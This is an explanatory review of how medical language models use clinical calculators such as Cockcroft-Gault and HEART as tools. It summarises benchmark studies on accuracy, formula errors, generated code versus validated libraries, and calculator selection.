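# Clinical calculators as tools for medical language models: accuracy, faithfulness and clinician trust

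## Clinical calculators and how a language model uses them

A clinical calculator is a published formula or point score that turns facts about a patient into a number or a risk category. The term also covers the software that runs it. Doctors use calculators to estimate how well the kidneys work or how likely a stroke is in someone with an irregular heartbeat, and to judge whether a person with chest pain can safely go home. Most calculators began as equations or tables in medical journals, but clinicians now mostly use them on a website, on a phone or inside the hospital record.

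Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text one small piece at a time. A clinician can ask one for a risk score in plain words instead of filling in a form. The model can then work out the number in its own text, or it can send the patient's data to a calculator and report the result. The second method gives a calculator-backed answer. Supporters expect such answers to be more accurate and easier to check, and therefore expect clinicians to trust them. Products that put chat and calculators side by side are already on the market. In November 2026, Mayo Clinic Platform launched a language-model chat inside the hospital record, together with 22 calculators that clinicians operate by typing or speaking (Pennic, 2026, *Mayo Clinic Platform Unveils EHR-Integrated Clinical Decision Support Engine Across 35+ Subspecialties*).

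### Formulas and point scores

Some calculators are equations. The Cockcroft-Gault formula, from 1976, estimates how fast the kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product of muscle, out of the blood:

creatinine clearance (mL/min) = (140 − age) × weight × (0.85 if female) / (72 × serum creatinine)

Age is in years, weight in kilograms, and serum (blood) creatinine in milligrams per decilitre. Each value a calculator needs is called an input, though papers often call it a "parameter". Creatinine is in the denominator because a high level suggests poor kidney function. Age and weight are a rough proxy for the patient's muscle mass, and the 0.85 adjusts for women producing less creatinine than men on average.

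For a woman of 78 who weighs 60 kg and has a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL, the formula gives a clearance of (140 − 78) × 60 × 0.85 / (72 × 1.4), which is 3,162 / 100.8, or about 31 mL/min. Drug doses often change at fixed clearances. For tenofovir, an HIV drug, *Evaluation of the Nova StatSensor® XpressTM Creatinine Point-Of-Care Handheld Analyzer* lists the adjustment points as 50, 30 and 10 mL/min. The woman is just above the 30 mL/min point, and a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL would have put her below it, at 29. *Renal Dose Adjustment in European Primary Care* (Dworakowska, Małyszko and Bujalska-Zadrożny, 2026) advises prescribers to read an estimate this close to a threshold as a range.

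Other calculators add up points. The HEART score, which emergency doctors use for chest pain, has five elements worth 0 to 2 points each. Backus, Six and colleagues (2011), in *Risk Scores for Patients with Chest Pain*, give the full table:

| Element | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Slightly suspicious | Moderately suspicious | Highly suspicious |
| ECG (heart tracing) | Normal | Non-specific disturbance | Significant ST depression |
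| Age | 45 or under | 45–65 | 65 or over |
| Risk factors | None known | One or two | Three or more, or known arterial disease |
| Troponin (a blood marker of heart damage) | Normal | 1–3 times the limit | Over 3 times the limit |

A HEART score of 0 to 3 means low risk, 4 to 6 intermediate and 7 to 10 high. The average risk of a heart attack, a procedure to open or bypass a coronary artery, or death within six weeks was 0.9%, 12% and 65% in those bands. The bands are decision categories that guide care, and the exact score within a band often matters less. *HEART Score Agreement Between Attending and Resident Emergency Medicine Physicians* describes current emergency practice, in which a score of 3 or less marks a patient as safe to send home without further stress testing.

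Suppose the same woman has chest pain, one risk factor, a normal ECG and normal troponin. She has 3 points before anyone rates her history. If the doctor finds her history slightly suspicious, she stays at 3 and can go home. If the doctor finds it moderately suspicious, she has 4 points and moves into the next category. The addition is trivial, but rating her history takes judgement. The table's age ranges also overlap, so a patient of exactly 65 could get 1 or 2 points, and whoever programs the score has to choose.

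CHA2DS2-VASc, another point score, estimates the yearly risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm. Its name lists its inputs: congestive heart failure, hypertension, age, diabetes, stroke, vascular disease and sex category. The 2s mark the items that count double, an age of 75 or more and a previous stroke.

Rule-based scores tend to need more inputs than equations. *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on 55 popular calculators. Its 36 equations take one to seven inputs each, and its 19 rule-based scores take three to 31.

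### From patient study to calculator

Researchers build most risk calculators from a group of patients whose outcomes they already know. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* (Cowley, Farewell and colleagues, 2019) describes three main stages: derivation, external validation and impact analysis. In derivation, researchers record candidate predictors, see which patients had the outcome, and fit a regression, a statistical model that gives each predictor a weight adjusted for the others.

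One of their examples predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. Female sex has a weight of 1.27, a history of motion sickness or of nausea and vomiting after surgery 0.65, not smoking 0.72, and opioid painkillers after the operation 0.78. The calculator adds a constant to the weights that apply to a patient and converts the sum into a probability with the function 1/(1 + e^−sum). Each weight is the logarithm of an odds ratio, so being female multiplies the odds by e^1.27, or about 3.6, other things equal.

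Few people would do that at a bedside, so researchers often turn weights into points. For a viral kidney disease score, *Development of BK polyomavirus-associated nephropathy risk prediction in kidney transplant recipients* divided every weight by the smallest one and rounded to the nearest whole number. Applied to the nausea weights, this method would give 2 points for female sex and 1 for each of the other factors. The points are easy to add up, but they lose some precision because weights of 0.65 and 0.78 both become 1 point.

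A new rule usually performs best on the patients whose data were used to derive it, so the later stages are needed to test it further. External validation tests the rule on other patients, preferably in several hospitals. Impact analysis measures whether clinicians who use it make better decisions. Cowley and colleagues advise against using a rule in practice after derivation alone, except arguably when a single hospital develops one for its own use.

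Not all well-known calculators were developed this way. The designers of HEART chose its elements and points based on expert opinion, without a regression, and then checked the score against the records of 122 patients at one hospital and 880 at several. According to *Kidney function estimation equations*, the data for Cockcroft-Gault came from 249 men at a single veterans' hospital in Canada. The study included no women, and *Glomerular Filtration Rate Assessment in Children* explains the formula's 0.85 factor for women as a correction for their lower creatinine production. Specialists no longer recommend the formula for routine estimates of kidney function, as Dworakowska and colleagues note, but many drug labels still use it to state dose limits.

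### Calculators in daily practice

The best-known source is MDCalc, a website and app that collects calculators from published research and guidelines. The company reports having more than 800 tools and 1.3 million US clinicians as users (MDCalc, 2025). *Clinical risk calculators informing the decision to admit* cites an older company estimate that about 65% of US physicians used the site every week at the start of 2018. Some of its pages also suggest what to do with a result, such as considering discharge. The underlying research varies in quality, and in December 2025 the company announced ratings of each tool for importance, scientific soundness and usability.

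The clinician still has to find the right page, look up each value in the record and type it in. *Why Are Large Language Models Bad at Medical Math?*, by a team from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, describes this manual entry as slow and error-prone. A calculator built into the hospital record can pull in an age or a laboratory result automatically. It has more trouble with facts written only in the text of a doctor's note, which language models are good at reading.

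### Where a model working alone goes wrong

To produce a score without help, a model must recall the rule, find the inputs in the patient's note and do the arithmetic. Khandekar and colleagues classified the errors of eight models by the first step that failed. When the prompt included no worked example, a wrong or missing rule accounted for more than half of each model's errors. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and the best current ones are far stronger, but the three categories are still useful for classifying errors.

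A language model reconstructs a formula from patterns in its training text rather than looking it up, so a calculator with more inputs gives it more to reconstruct. QRISK3, a British score for the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, uses 21 inputs. In *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models*, Imrie, Rauba and van der Schaar (2025) asked GPT-4 ten times to list them. It typically got about 20 right, but it left out at least one every time and added some that do not belong, such as asthma, in nine of the ten lists. In *MedMCP-Calc* (2026), a test built around realistic calculator tasks, strong models handled common calculators adequately but did much worse on less common ones.

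Even a famous formula circulates in several versions. Cockcroft-Gault has 72 in the denominator when creatinine is in mg/dL and 0.814 when it is in micromoles per litre, the unit most European laboratories use. The woman's 1.4 mg/dL is about 124 micromoles per litre, and either version gives a clearance of 31 mL/min if the constant matches the unit. Using 72 with 124 gives 0.35 mL/min, which any doctor would reject. Forgetting the 0.85 is more dangerous because it gives 37, a believable result on the same side of the threshold but much further from it.

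Arithmetic is a separate weakness, since the model generates digits the same way it generates words. *MedMCP-Calc* found frequent arithmetic errors mainly in smaller models. Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, point out that when recall, reading and arithmetic all happen in one stretch of generated text, a small mistake can make the answer wrong without showing where it arose. MDCalc makes the fair point that a model sounds the same whether it is right or wrong, though the company has a commercial interest in saying so.

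### A tool call, step by step

A tool call is a structured request in which the model specifies a program and its inputs. The program runs outside the model, and the result goes back to the model. Imrie and colleagues built such systems around QRISK3 and CHA2DS2-VASc, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o with no extra training. Beforehand, they gave the model a short description of what each tool does, when to use it, and the format of its inputs and output. Other developers connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for doing so.

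Suppose a doctor asks such a system for the creatinine clearance of the woman of 78, to check a dose.

1. The model picks a calculator. It compares the question with the tool descriptions and settles on Cockcroft-Gault.
2. It fills in the inputs. From the patient's note it takes age 78, female, 60 kg and creatinine 1.4 mg/dL, and writes each value into a named field. This reading-out is called extraction.
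3. Code runs. Ordinary software applies the formula, and the same inputs produce the same 31.4 every time.
4. The result returns to the model as a piece of text in the conversation.
5. The model writes the reply, perhaps that her clearance is about 31 mL/min, just above the cut-off of 30.

The model can repeat this loop. In the systems of Imrie and colleagues, at each turn it either calls a tool or reasons in text about what to do next, so a doctor can ask what the risk would be if one value changed and get a new calculation.

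Reliability improves because the language model has no part in step 3. Steps 1, 2 and 5 are still text generation and have its usual weaknesses. Before step 1, the model also has to decide to call a tool. *MedMCP-Calc* found that models rarely used outside tools or looked up a calculator's rules, and mostly relied on memory.

A tool call leaves a record to inspect. Imrie and colleagues added a "source" view that shows the user whether the model used a tool, which one, and with what input. This kind of display is a trace, which shows which calculator ran, on which inputs, from which source and with what result.

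### Retrieved documents and home-made code

Calling a calculator is one form of grounding, which means tying an answer to something outside the model. Another is retrieval, where the system searches guidelines, papers or records and gives the model the relevant passages before it answers. Retrieval can supply the correct Cockcroft-Gault formula, including the 0.85 factor, but the model still has to apply it. For this reason, *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* distinguishes retrieval tools, which supply evidence, from computational tools, which turn inputs into estimates.

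A model can also write a short program for each question and have a computer run it, which takes care of the arithmetic. But the model writes the formula anew each time, and a program that leaves out the 0.85 will return 36.9 even though its arithmetic is correct. Zhong and colleagues object that in MedRaC, an earlier system that looks up the formula and then generates code for every case, a wrong formula or faulty code can still carry through to the answer. With a fixed calculator, people can test the code once and use the same code for every later patient.

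Some systems combine generated code with fixed calculators. Zhong and colleagues let a language model write the calculator itself from retrieved rules, test it on eight past cases, repair it in up to four rounds, then store it for reuse. They concede that eight random cases may miss a branch or a boundary. An error in how a HEART calculator scores a patient aged exactly 65, for example, could go undetected. *AgentMD* describes the same idea on a much larger scale. A language model screened 339,952 PubMed article records and flagged 33,033 as possible sources of a new risk score, from which the system drafted and checked calculators. All these designs roughly match the division of labour that *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* recommends, in which validated tools do the computing and the language model chooses among them and explains the result.

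### The argument and its links

Published tests report large gains in accuracy when models call calculators. Getting from there to well-placed trust takes a longer argument, with a premise at each step:

1. The number is right, meaning that the program computes what the published rule prescribes.
2. The calculator suits this patient and this question.
3. The inputs are right.
4. The text of the reply follows from the result.
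5. The clinician can check the answer.
6. The clinician therefore trusts the answer when it deserves trust, and acts accordingly.

A tool call directly ensures only the first premise, and only if the code is correct. The other premises need separate evidence, and modest failure rates add up. If each of the first four premises held 95% of the time, and they failed independently, all four would hold together about 81% of the time.

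An answer is correct if it is true of the patient, and faithful if it follows from the source or tool result offered as its basis. Suppose the 78-year-old woman has lost weight since her last entry in the record and now weighs 55 kg. The formula gives a clearance of about 29 at that weight, but the calculator used the recorded weight and returned 31. A reply that puts her at 31, above the threshold, is faithful to the calculator's result but wrong about her. A reply that gave the 31 and called it below the threshold would be unfaithful, even though her clearance is in fact below the threshold.

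Verifiability is whether a clinician can check the answer with the information shown and in the time available. Trust is a clinician's stated confidence in an answer, or willingness to use it. Reliance is whether the clinician adopts, changes or rejects the answer. Trust and reliance can differ, since a doctor may voice doubts about a chatbot and still prescribe the dose it supports. Appropriate reliance means adopting correct advice and resisting incorrect advice. For the woman who has lost weight, appropriate reliance would require the doctor to notice "60 kg" in the trace, look at the patient and weigh her again.

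## Does the calculator make the number right?

A calculator applies the published rule and does the arithmetic, so the language model doesn't have to. How much this helps depends on how many of the model's wrong answers came from recalling the rule incorrectly or making arithmetic mistakes. It also depends on the alternatives, since pasting the formula into the prompt or letting the model write and run its own code might remove most of the same errors without anyone having to build a calculator.

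### The test behind most of the evidence

Most of the numbers come from MedCalc-Bench, a test covering 55 calculators that Khandekar and colleagues published in 2024. Each of its 1,047 items has a patient note, a question asking for one value, the expected answer and a worked explanation. The team started with more than 180,000 public notes, including anonymised case reports and exam vignettes. They used GPT-3.5 to find notes that suited each calculator and GPT-4 to extract the values, which medical professionals then checked and corrected. Only 34 of the 55 calculators had a usable note. The team generated notes from templates for ten of the others, all equations, and clinicians wrote notes for the remaining eleven, all point scores.

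A point score or a date has to match the expected answer exactly. Any other result passes if it is within 5%. For the 78-year-old woman whose creatinine clearance is 31.4 mL/min, any answer from 29.8 to 32.9 would pass, including some below 30 mL/min, where the tenofovir dose changes.

GPT-4 did best of the eight models in the original study. It got 20.8% of the items right when it had to answer at once, 37.9% when it reasoned step by step, and 50.9% when the prompt also contained a worked example for the same calculator. In some wrong answers, the only mistake was arithmetic. When asked for a patient's LDL cholesterol, GPT-4 wrote the correct formula with the correct values, 215 − 10 − 385/5, but gave the result as 142 instead of 128.

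Those scores are outdated, partly because the models are old and partly because the answer key contained mistakes. Later studies mostly use MedCalc-Bench Verified, a corrected version with 1,100 test cases, 20 for each calculator. Some researchers have cleaned the original themselves. Scores on different versions are only roughly comparable.

### Purpose-built calculators against general tools

The most direct test of calculators as tools used a different set of 48 tasks. Goodell, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations*, first gave the tasks to ChatGPT without help, and it answered wrongly in a third of 212 trials. Over a further 10,000 trials they then gave LLaMa and GPT models one of three aids: retrieved documents, a code interpreter in which the model could run programs it had written, or a set of purpose-built calculators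 called OpenMedCalc. The team built OpenMedCalc because sites such as MDCalc are designed for human users and a model cannot easily operate them, as they explain in *Why Are Large Language Models Bad at Medical Math?*

With OpenMedCalc, the share of wrong answers fell from 88% to 16% for the LLaMa models and from 64% to 4.8% for the GPT models. The calculators also beat retrieval alone and the code interpreter alone, according to the review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* This is probably because only the purpose-built calculators both supplied the rule and did the arithmetic.

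Both model families used the same calculators, yet the LLaMa models were wrong more than three times as often. If the calculators' code was sound, the difference must come from the steps left to the model, such as choosing a calculator, filling in its inputs and reporting the result. The gains were large partly because these models did so badly unaided. A model that is wrong 64% of the time can improve far more with a calculator than one that is wrong 15% of the time.

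### Right answers with wrong formulas

Scoring only the final number can make an unaided model look better than it is. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, give the example of a man of 57 with a diabetic foot, a blood glucose of 527 mg/dL and a measured sodium of 127 mmol/L. High glucose dilutes the sodium in the blood, and the Hillier equation corrects for this:

corrected sodium = measured sodium + 0.024 × (glucose − 100) = 127 + 0.024 × 427 = 137.2

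The model computed 127 + 0.016 × 527 and got 135.4. It used the wrong coefficient and failed to subtract 100 from 527, and the two mistakes partly cancelled out. The benchmark marked the answer correct because its 5% margin accepts anything from 130.4 to 144.1, a range that includes both low and normal sodium levels.

Wang and colleagues therefore scored four steps in order: the formula, the values taken from the note, the arithmetic and the final answer. Another language model judged each step, and an answer counted as correct only if all four passed. They removed 108 items they considered faulty or outdated and applied this scoring to the remaining 940. GPT-4o's accuracy was 62.7% under the usual scoring and 43.6% under theirs.

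Part of the 19-point difference may not be luck. The stepwise method also tightens the numerical tolerance, to 0.005 for an answer with two decimal places, so some answers may have failed for small inaccuracies. It is unclear how strictly the judge enforced this, because its instructions, as printed in the paper, were to accept reasonable rounding. On a sample of 46 questions, the judge agreed with medical experts about as often as two experts agreed with each other. It matched the experts on 90% of the formulas (compared with 85% between the two experts), 88% of the calculations (89%) and 78% of the extracted values (85%).

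Comparisons based on final answers probably understate the benefit of calculators, because a model that calls a correct Hillier calculator cannot reach an acceptable number through an incorrect equation.

### The rule matters more than the sums

Wang and colleagues also built MedRaC, the system that combines a retrieved formula with generated code. It scored 64.7% with GPT-4o-mini. Accuracy fell to 53.1% when they removed the code and let the model do its own arithmetic, and to 25.6% when they kept the code but removed the retrieved formula. GPT-4o-mini scored higher than that, about 31%, when it reasoned in plain text with neither aid, so running code did not help when the model had the wrong formula.

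Error counts for a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, show the same division. Another language model sorted the errors, and one answer can contain several.

| Help given to the model | Formula errors | Arithmetic errors | Wrong values from the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 757 | 426 | 301 |
| Code only | 776 | 91 | 416 |
| Retrieved formula only | 211 | 318 | 213 |
| Both | 170 | 74 | 237 |

Code removed nearly four-fifths of the arithmetic errors but did not reduce formula errors. Retrieval removed nearly three-quarters of the formula errors and a quarter of the arithmetic errors. The error labels are rough, since the model that assigned them agreed with experts only about three-quarters of the time on these categories, but the differences are too large for mislabeling to explain. Errors in reading the note fell much less and need a separate fix.

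The measured benefit of code also depends on which model judges the calculations. Among GPT-4o-mini's answers with the right formula and values, a DeepSeek judge marked 97.8% of the calculations correct with code and 76.5% without. In the same comparison, GPT-4.1 marked 99.0% correct with code and 96.4% without.

MedRaC raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 43.9% to 64.4% on equations, but only from 43.1% to 51.0% on point scores. A single worked example in the prompt did better on point scores, reaching 62.2%. A worked example shows how someone turned the words of a note into points, which neither a formula nor a code interpreter can show.

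In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) gave models an "open-book" prompt containing the calculator's specification, which is its formula or scoring table and its inputs with their units. He argues that no doctor memorises the scoring table for a complicated intensive-care score, so testing whether a model has done so reveals little about its clinical ability. On all 1,100 cases of the Verified test, the specification raised the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range Chinese model, from 51.9% to 81.5%. Detailed instructions on how to proceed added only another half a percentage point. On a sample of 275 cases, the newer GLM-4.7 improved from 36.0% to 85.5% with the specification.

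Oddly, the newer model started much lower. Both models had access to a Python environment, though nobody told them to use it, and they ran in different software. Krohn-Grimberghe suspects that GLM-4.6V did some of its calculations in Python during the baseline run. GLM-4.7's 36.0% fits this suspicion, because it is close to the best score of 34.8% on a public leaderboard for models answering directly. If he is right, GLM-4.6V's baseline of 51.9% is too high for an unaided model, and its gain of about 30 points measures what a formula adds for a model that already has some help with arithmetic.

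The open-book runs may also have used Python, so the 81.5% does not establish that models calculate well in text once they have the formula. The specifications also came from the benchmark's own repository, so they indicated which version of a formula to use.

Krohn-Grimberghe used these results to estimate how well a strong model might do on the whole test. He gave GPT-5.2-Thinking, with search and tools, the 198 cases that GLM-4.6V still got wrong with the specification and the extra instructions. It solved 140. Adding these to the 902 that GLM-4.6V had solved gives 1,042 out of 1,100, or 94.7%. Of the other 58, he blamed 19 on the answer key or the scoring and could not decide about ten. Counting those 29 as correct gives 97.4%.

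GPT-5.2-Thinking was not tested on the 902 easier cases. The estimate counts them all as solved because it is the stronger model. That is plausible but generous, since strong models sometimes fail cases that weaker ones get right. If it had missed 3% of them, the lower figure would be about 92%. The estimate is also not a strict ceiling, because Krohn-Grimberghe attributes the last 29 errors to the model, and a better model might avoid them.

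### A fixed library against code written for each case

If the model's main difficulty is the rule, and the rule can be put in its prompt, a library of finished calculators may be unnecessary. Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues tested this in September 2026 in *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, using the 1,100 Verified cases. They ran two versions of the open model Qwen2.5, with 7 billion and 32 billion adjustable weights, five times each.

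One method was a hand-written library of 22 calculators, which covers 440 cases and gives no answer to the other 660. In another, the model wrote a new Python program for each case, and a restricted program runner with no medical formulas of its own executed it. In a third, the model did the arithmetic in text. For the fairest comparison, the researchers gave the model the whole note, the formula and the correct input values in both the code and text methods. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

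| Method | 7B, 440 covered cases | 7B, all cases | 32B, 440 covered cases | 32B, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library, correct values supplied | 100 | 40.0 | 100 | 40.0 |
| Library, model reads the values | 97.1 | 38.8 | 97.5 | 39.0 |
| Model writes code, formula and values supplied | 84.2 | 75.3 | 98.6 | 90.5 |
| Model calculates in text, formula and values supplied | 83.6 | 72.0 | 91.5 | 83.5 |
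| Model writes code, nothing supplied but the note and question | 39.6 | 28.0 | 57.5 | 44.7 |

The smaller model scored 3.3 percentage points higher when it wrote code than when it calculated in text, and the larger model scored 7.1 points higher. Cases for the same calculator tend to succeed or fail together, so the researchers estimated uncertainty by resampling whole calculators. By that method, the 1,100 cases provide as much information as 120 to 190 independent ones. The 95% interval for the gain is −3.5 to 10.4 points for the smaller model, which includes zero, and 0.5 to 14.6 points for the larger.

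Even the larger model's gain depends heavily on four calculators that use formulas guidelines have since replaced. On those four, code scored 90.0% and text arithmetic 36.5%. Without them, code's advantage shrinks to 3.4 points, with an interval that includes zero. Three of the four (the Framingham heart-risk score, the MDRD kidney equation and the MELD-Na liver score) use logarithms or fractional powers, which Krohn-Grimberghe also found that models often get slightly wrong. An interpreter is probably worth using for calculations like these, and matters much less when the calculation is one subtraction and one division.

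A broken program usually produces no answer, so a clinician can see that it has failed, whereas a wrong number looks like any other. Accuracy alone misses this advantage of code. With the smaller model, 6.7% of attempts to write code gave no valid result and 18.0% gave a wrong one. Text arithmetic always gave an answer, and 28.0% of those answers were wrong.

Results for other small models varied. Mistral-7B did worse with code (31.4%) than with text arithmetic (39.1%), and nearly a third of its attempts gave no valid answer. Phi-3.5-mini did slightly better with code (57.1%) than with text (53.0%). Neither difference is statistically clear. Training can probably fix much of Mistral's problem with code. Ming, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding*, trained a Mistral-7B model on the benchmark's training cases, once to answer directly and once to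 write a program. It scored 37.3% with direct answers and 57.9% with programs. For LLaMA3-8B, the figures were 33.4% and 54.4%. However, the training cases covered the same 55 calculators as the test, so the models could have memorized the formulas.

A model can still make mistakes when it writes code from the correct formula and values. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues read 60 such failures from each Qwen model. Wrong values or units accounted for 46 of the smaller model's failures and 32 of the larger's, often because the program converted a number that was already in the right unit. Another 24 of the larger model's failures came from following the wrong branch of a rule, such as choosing a band one too high or too low in a scoring table. The researchers compare these to a tired clinician's mistakes, but a tested calculator would not make them.

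When the models had an interpreter but not the formula and the values, accuracy fell by more than 45 points for both (last row of the table). Systems that give a model only an interpreter risk a similar loss. The experiment removed the formula and the values together, so it cannot show which mattered more.

One of the cases asked for a woman's creatinine clearance, using a version of Cockcroft-Gault in which body mass index determines which weight to use. Given the formula and values, the smaller model wrote a program that used her ideal weight of 52.8 kg and returned 40.96, almost exactly the expected answer. Without them, it calculated a different ideal weight, then used her actual weight of 61 kg and returned 46.81. Both programs implemented Cockcroft-Gault and ran without an error message.

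### Calculators that a model writes once

Zhong and colleagues built a system that stores its calculators for reuse. They had GPT-5.5, a much stronger model than Qwen2.5, write programs for all 55 calculators, then tested the programs on the correct input values so that mistakes in reading notes could not affect the results. Programs written in one attempt gave the right answer in 74.5% of cases, which rose to 94.9% with retrieved rules and several rounds of testing and repair.

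Neither set of programs ever crashed, but about a quarter of the answers from the first set were wrong, even though a strong 2026 model had written the code. Some of these errors may involve the benchmark's conventions for rounding, units or dates rather than medicine, and the experiment does not separate the effect of the retrieved rules from that of the repairs. Even so, running without crashing is poor evidence that a program contains the right rule.

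A small model did much better with the stored programs. Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to answer the questions directly, and it scored 69.5%. When they trained it only to read the inputs and pass them to the stored programs, the complete system scored 86.7%. Both versions used the same base model and the same 1,100 test cases, so this is one of the cleaner measurements of what calculators add. The result applies only to calculators the system already has, because every test question concerned one of its 55 calculators.

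### The best case for each design

The strongest evidence for a validated library is that even a small model does well with it. In the experiment by Ocampo Osorio and colleagues, the smaller Qwen model read the values from the note itself and, with the library's help, still got 97.1% of the covered cases right. The larger model got 97.5%. The smaller model gave wrong answers in only 1.4% of cases and the larger in 0.5%, because the system usually declined to answer when it could not read the values properly. A hospital could therefore run a small, cheap model on its own computers and get numbers about as good as a larger model's.

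The drawback is limited coverage, because somebody has to write, test and maintain every calculator, and a question outside the library gets no answer. The 22 calculators in this experiment were laboratory, physical and date calculations chosen for convenience. They included no point scores, so the 97% is not evidence of accuracy on HEART or CHA2DS2-VASc. Using a model to build the library makes it larger but somewhat less reliable. *AgentMD* produced more than 2,000 calculators this way, and a sample of 100 passed 91.6% of their unit tests, which are small checks with known answers.

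Having the model write code for each case makes most sense where no calculator exists. On the 660 cases the calculator library didn't cover, the larger Qwen model's programs were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 78.2% when it did the arithmetic in text. On the 440 cases the library did cover, the programs' accuracy was within 1.4 points of the library's. Someone had to supply the correct formula to get these results, but adding a formula to a prompt is much less work than building and testing software. The approach also improves as models do, since the larger Qwen model made far fewer coding mistakes than the smaller one.

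A strong general model can also choose what to recall and what to compute. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from February 2026, scored 86.2% on the Verified test with a Python interpreter. Zhong and colleagues cite this figure beside the 86.7% for their own system, a pipeline built for these 55 calculators, and grant that the difference is too small to establish an advantage. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, had scored 61.3% with Python, according to Krohn-Grimberghe's survey, although part of the rise may come from corrections to the test. Newer models may do better without anyone having to maintain a pipeline.

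However, these 55 calculators are among the most popular on MDCalc, so a model has had many chances to learn them from its training text. The Sonnet result is weaker evidence about rare calculators, on which even strong models did much worse in *MedMCP-Calc*. The tie can also be read in favour of the system of Zhong and colleagues, which used only an 8-billion-weight model to read the notes.

Ocampo Osorio and colleagues recommend a hybrid system that uses a verified calculator where one exists, has the model write code where one doesn't, and gives no answer where neither is reliable. They tested a simple version with the correct formulas and values supplied, using the calculator library for the 440 cases it covered and generated code for the other 660. It scored 81.6% with the smaller model and 91.1% with the larger. For the larger model, that is only half a percentage point more than generated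 code alone.

The hybrid did much worse, at 51.6% and 60.9%, when the library had to take its values from the note. Judging by the totals, the fallback programs in that setting were given neither the formula nor the values, and they accounted for most of the drop.

The 91% average also combines two routes that differ widely in accuracy. Given the right inputs, the larger model's hybrid was always exact when the number came from the library, but wrong about one time in seven when it came from generated code. The two numbers look the same on the screen unless the system shows which route produced them.

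## Is it the right calculator, and is the calculator right?

Most accuracy figures so far come from MedCalc-Bench, which names the calculator in the question and treats that calculator's output as the correct answer. Doctors often ask something vaguer, such as whether a dose is safe for a patient's kidneys, and the system then has to choose a calculator itself, which the benchmark doesn't test. The benchmark also can't detect an outdated formula, or a score that predicts badly for the kind of patient being assessed, because it marks any answer that matches the calculator's output as correct.

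The choice of equation matters for the 78-year-old woman. Cockcroft-Gault puts her creatinine clearance at 31 mL/min, just above the 30 at which the tenofovir dose changes. CKD-EPI 2021 puts her at about 39 mL/min per 1.73 square metres of body surface. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues note that a US task force recommends CKD-EPI 2021 for estimating kidney function. Both numbers are calculated correctly, but the dose limit refers to Cockcroft-Gault, so that is the right calculator here. A system that chose the newer equation would make her look safely above the limit.

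### Choosing from a list

Wan, Jin and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of calculator choice in *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support*, giving nine language models 1,009 multiple-choice questions. The researchers searched published case reports for patients whose doctors had used one of 35 popular calculators, cut each report off just before the calculator appeared, and asked which calculator to use. Each question had five options, the last of which was always "none of the above" and was correct a fifth of the time.

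OpenAI's o1 did best, answering 75.4% of all the questions correctly. On a subset of 100 that two medical trainees also answered, o1 scored 66.0%, which was clearly worse than one trainee (90.0%) and about level with the other (69.0%). Two trainees are too few to represent doctors in general, and all nine models are now old.

The reviewers blamed 49.3% of the best models' errors on misunderstanding the case and only 7.1% on not knowing the calculators. GPT-4o, for example, sometimes assumed that a patient with an existing SOFA score (a measure of organ failure) did not need another.

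Some of the errors are debatable. The expected answer was the calculator used in the case report, but the reviewers accepted some of the models' other choices as appropriate. They also marked o1 wrong for stating that a calculator for the risk of heart attack and stroke is only for people with no history of cardiovascular disease. That statement is reasonable for the standard US risk equations, which doctors use to decide on preventive treatment.

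In another respect, the test was too easy because Wan and colleagues never put calculators with similar purposes in the same question. A model never had to choose between CURB-65 and the Pneumonia Severity Index, which both grade pneumonia. Choosing between Cockcroft-Gault and CKD-EPI is the same kind of problem.

### Vague requests and several calculators at once

Real requests come without a list of options, and some need more than one calculator. *MedCalc-Pro* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) covers these situations with 2,268 test cases and 77 calculators. In the simplest cases, the question names one calculator. In others, it describes a clinical goal, such as assessing a patient's risks of stroke and bleeding before prescribing a blood thinner, and the system has to work out which calculators to run. A third group has nested calculators, where one needs another's result as an input.

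The team also built a system for the task. It rewrites the request in several ways, searches the library for matching calculators, lets the model choose from a shortlist, and checks the inputs before running a calculator. The table shows its results with the open model gpt-oss-120b. The selection score, F1, falls when the system misses a calculator or adds one that is not in the answer key.

| Type of case | Cases | Selection score (out of 100) | Correct results (%) |
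|---|---|---|---|
| One calculator, named | 1,048 | 99.6 | 80.2 |
| Several calculators, not named | 1,158 | 60.0 | 59.5 |
| Nested calculators, not named | 62 | 87.2 | 75.8 |

The system nearly always selects the right calculator when the question names it, and does much worse when the question doesn't. A large part of the difficulty is probably not knowing how many calculators a case needs. Vague wording can't be the only reason, since the system handled the nested cases fairly well and they are also vague, although there are only 62 of them.

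Other designs did worse. MedRaC, the system that retrieves a formula and then generates code, had a selection score of 86.6 on named calculators, about 20 on cases needing several unnamed ones, and zero on nested cases. Zhao and colleagues explain that its search failed to find the formulas when the request described only a clinical goal.

The size of the library also affects selection. When the researchers removed the search step and let the model choose from all 77 calculators, its selection score on named calculators fell from 99.6 to 79.7. MDCalc has more than ten times as many calculators, so a system connected to all of them would depend heavily on a good search.

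The 60.0 may be too low, because a system would lose points for adding a sensible calculator that wasn't on the "required" list. The team built 1,066 of the 1,158 cases by merging MedCalc-Bench items that shared a patient note and having GPT-5.1 write a vague request for each patient. The required calculators in those cases are therefore the ones MedCalc-Bench happened to test with each note.

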